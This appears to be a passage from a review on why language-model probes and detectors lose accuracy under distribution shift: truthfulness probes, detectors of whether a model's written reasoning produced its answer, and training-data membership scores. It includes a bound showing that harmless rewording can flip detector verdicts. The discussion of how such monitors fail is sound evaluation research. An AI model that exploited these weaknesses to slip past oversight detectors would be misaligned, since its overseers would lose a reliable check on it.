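Losses rose with perplexity, but not linearly. Average perplexity was 8.6 for textbook wording, 13.1 for patients' questions, 51.6 for casual language and 62.0 for clinical notes, and the losses for the last three were 4.7, 7.9 and 14.4 points. The first 4.5-unit increase in perplexity therefore came with a loss of 4.7 points, and the next 38.5 units added only 3.2 points.

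Distance doesn't explain the large loss on MedMCQA either. When the team rewrote 100 of its short questions as MedQA-style case descriptions but kept the answers, average AUROC stayed at 0.56. When they also had the answers rewritten by the model that had produced the training data, it rose to 0.73. The loss may therefore come from how the exam's writers wrote the answers, especially the wrong ones, although the second test also made the questions more like the training data.

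### Near-perfect baselines

Very high baseline AUROCs differ too little to help choose between probes. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained one copy of a language model on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, then used a probe to tell the two copies' activations apart. This task differs from recognising false statements in a single model.

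The probes for all five models had baseline AUROCs of at least 0.9997. On MMLU questions, four of the five lost less than one point, and the fifth, for Pythia-1.4B, lost 8.7. On reworded versions of questions from the original dataset, all five fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, close to chance (0.5). A near-perfect baseline therefore did not guarantee a small loss. It's odd that changing the subject did so much less damage than changing the wording. Testing the same held-out questions in their original wording would show whether the rewording caused the whole fall.

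### Stable ranking, unstable verdicts

Users often need a yes-or-no verdict, which depends on a cut-off as well as on the ranking. For one language model in Mishra and colleagues' study, the cut-off that best balanced false positives and false negatives ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the four styles.

Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) prove in *SIFT* that a high baseline AUROC does not limit how often a harmless change flips a detector's verdicts. Their detectors judge whether the reasoning a language model writes down actually produced its answer, but the argument applies to any classifier with a cut-off.

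Let m be the distance of a case's score from the cut-off. Let Δ be the change in some irrelevant feature, such as the length of the text, and γ the classifier's sensitivity to it. If Δ is equally likely to be positive or negative and is unrelated to m, then for small changes

share of flipped verdicts ≥ ½ × P(|m| ≤ γ|Δ|).

A verdict can flip only if the score changes by at least its distance from the cut-off, and half of the changes that large go toward the cut-off. If m, the signed distance from the cut-off, is normally distributed around zero and every score changes by half a standard deviation of m, at least 19% of the verdicts flip. For changes of a full standard deviation, the figure is 34%.

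AUROC doesn't appear in the bound because two detectors with the same AUROC can be affected differently by the same shift. For example, one detector gives every positive case a score of 0.52 and every negative case 0.48, while another gives them 0.90 and 0.10. Both use a cut-off of 0.50 and have an AUROC of 1. If rewording moves each score up or down by 0.05 at random, half of the first detector's verdicts flip and its AUROC drops to 0.75. The second detector's verdicts and AUROC don't change.

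The theorem doesn't establish whether detectors with a high AUROC flip more often in practice. Mohammad and colleagues tested six detectors on new subject areas, new language models and another language. The detector with the highest baseline, 0.85, averaged 0.61 across the three changes, while the one with the lowest, 0.75, averaged 0.68.

Across the six detectors, baseline AUROC has a correlation of −0.61 with average shifted AUROC and +0.91 with the loss. If baseline and shifted AUROC were unrelated, the correlation with the loss would still be about 0.76 through coupling, because the loss is calculated from the baseline. This looks like a trade-off across models in the strong sense, since detectors with higher baseline AUROC tend to have lower AUROC after the shift. But six detectors are too few to be sure, and the researchers trained the one with the lowest baseline to resist such shifts.

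### When AUROC rises

A change in the data can also raise AUROC without making a classifier better at its intended task. In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied scores that estimate whether a text was part of a language model's training data. They matched training texts with other texts on word frequencies and, where possible, on date and quality. A simple classifier given only the words did no better than chance on the matched texts, so any success the scores still have on them should come from the language model's behaviour.

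They then replaced the matched training texts in seven domains with randomly chosen ones. The AUROC of each of the 14 scoring methods they compared changed significantly in at least three domains, and the largest change was a rise of 0.42. On a collection of mathematical web pages, the AUROC of a perplexity-based score rose by 0.29, while that of Zlib, which adjusts for how easily a text compresses, fell by 0.31. Their average AUROCs on the matched data were similar, at 0.65 and 0.68, so the baselines did not predict that the two would move in opposite directions.

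When the two groups of texts differ in age or vocabulary, the perplexity score can separate them by those differences, so the rise in AUROC doesn't mean that the score became better at recognising training data. Shi, Xiang and colleagues therefore treat a rise as a distortion just as much as a fall.

### Consistency and degradation

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that language models answer more consistently on tasks where they are more accurate. In Haller and colleagues' figures, classifier AUROC tends to fall faster under distribution shift on MMLU subjects where it starts higher. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the first is about the consistency of a model's answers and the second is about how well a classifier reads truthfulness inside the model.

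The researchers observed different things. A model's answer can stay the same while the separation between its true and false scores shrinks, as long as the correct option still has the highest score. This can't be the whole explanation, because P(True) also uses the model's output and its AUROC falls for most of the models. The strength of the changes probably matters too, since Ashury-Tahan and colleagues made light changes to the prompt, while some of Haller and colleagues' statements had stray punctuation every five characters.

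The two measures also favour opposite conclusions. A model that reliably knows most of the answers in an easy dataset will score well on both accuracy and consistency, whereas a degradation slope tends to be steeper where AUROC starts higher, because there is more to lose. Suppose a model's AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.80 on an easy subject and from 0.60 to 0.575 on a hard one, over the same rise in perplexity. AUROC loses a quarter of its above-chance value on both subjects, but the slope is four times as steep on the easy one. The same model could easily give more consistent answers on the easy subject.

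The plots also differ in that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues combined models and datasets, while Haller and colleagues compared subjects with the model held fixed. In both plots, much of the variation in the baseline comes from how hard the questions are, so neither result shows whether a better model loses less on the same questions. A direct test would apply both measures to the same models, questions and rewordings, and calculate the correlations across models separately for each dataset.
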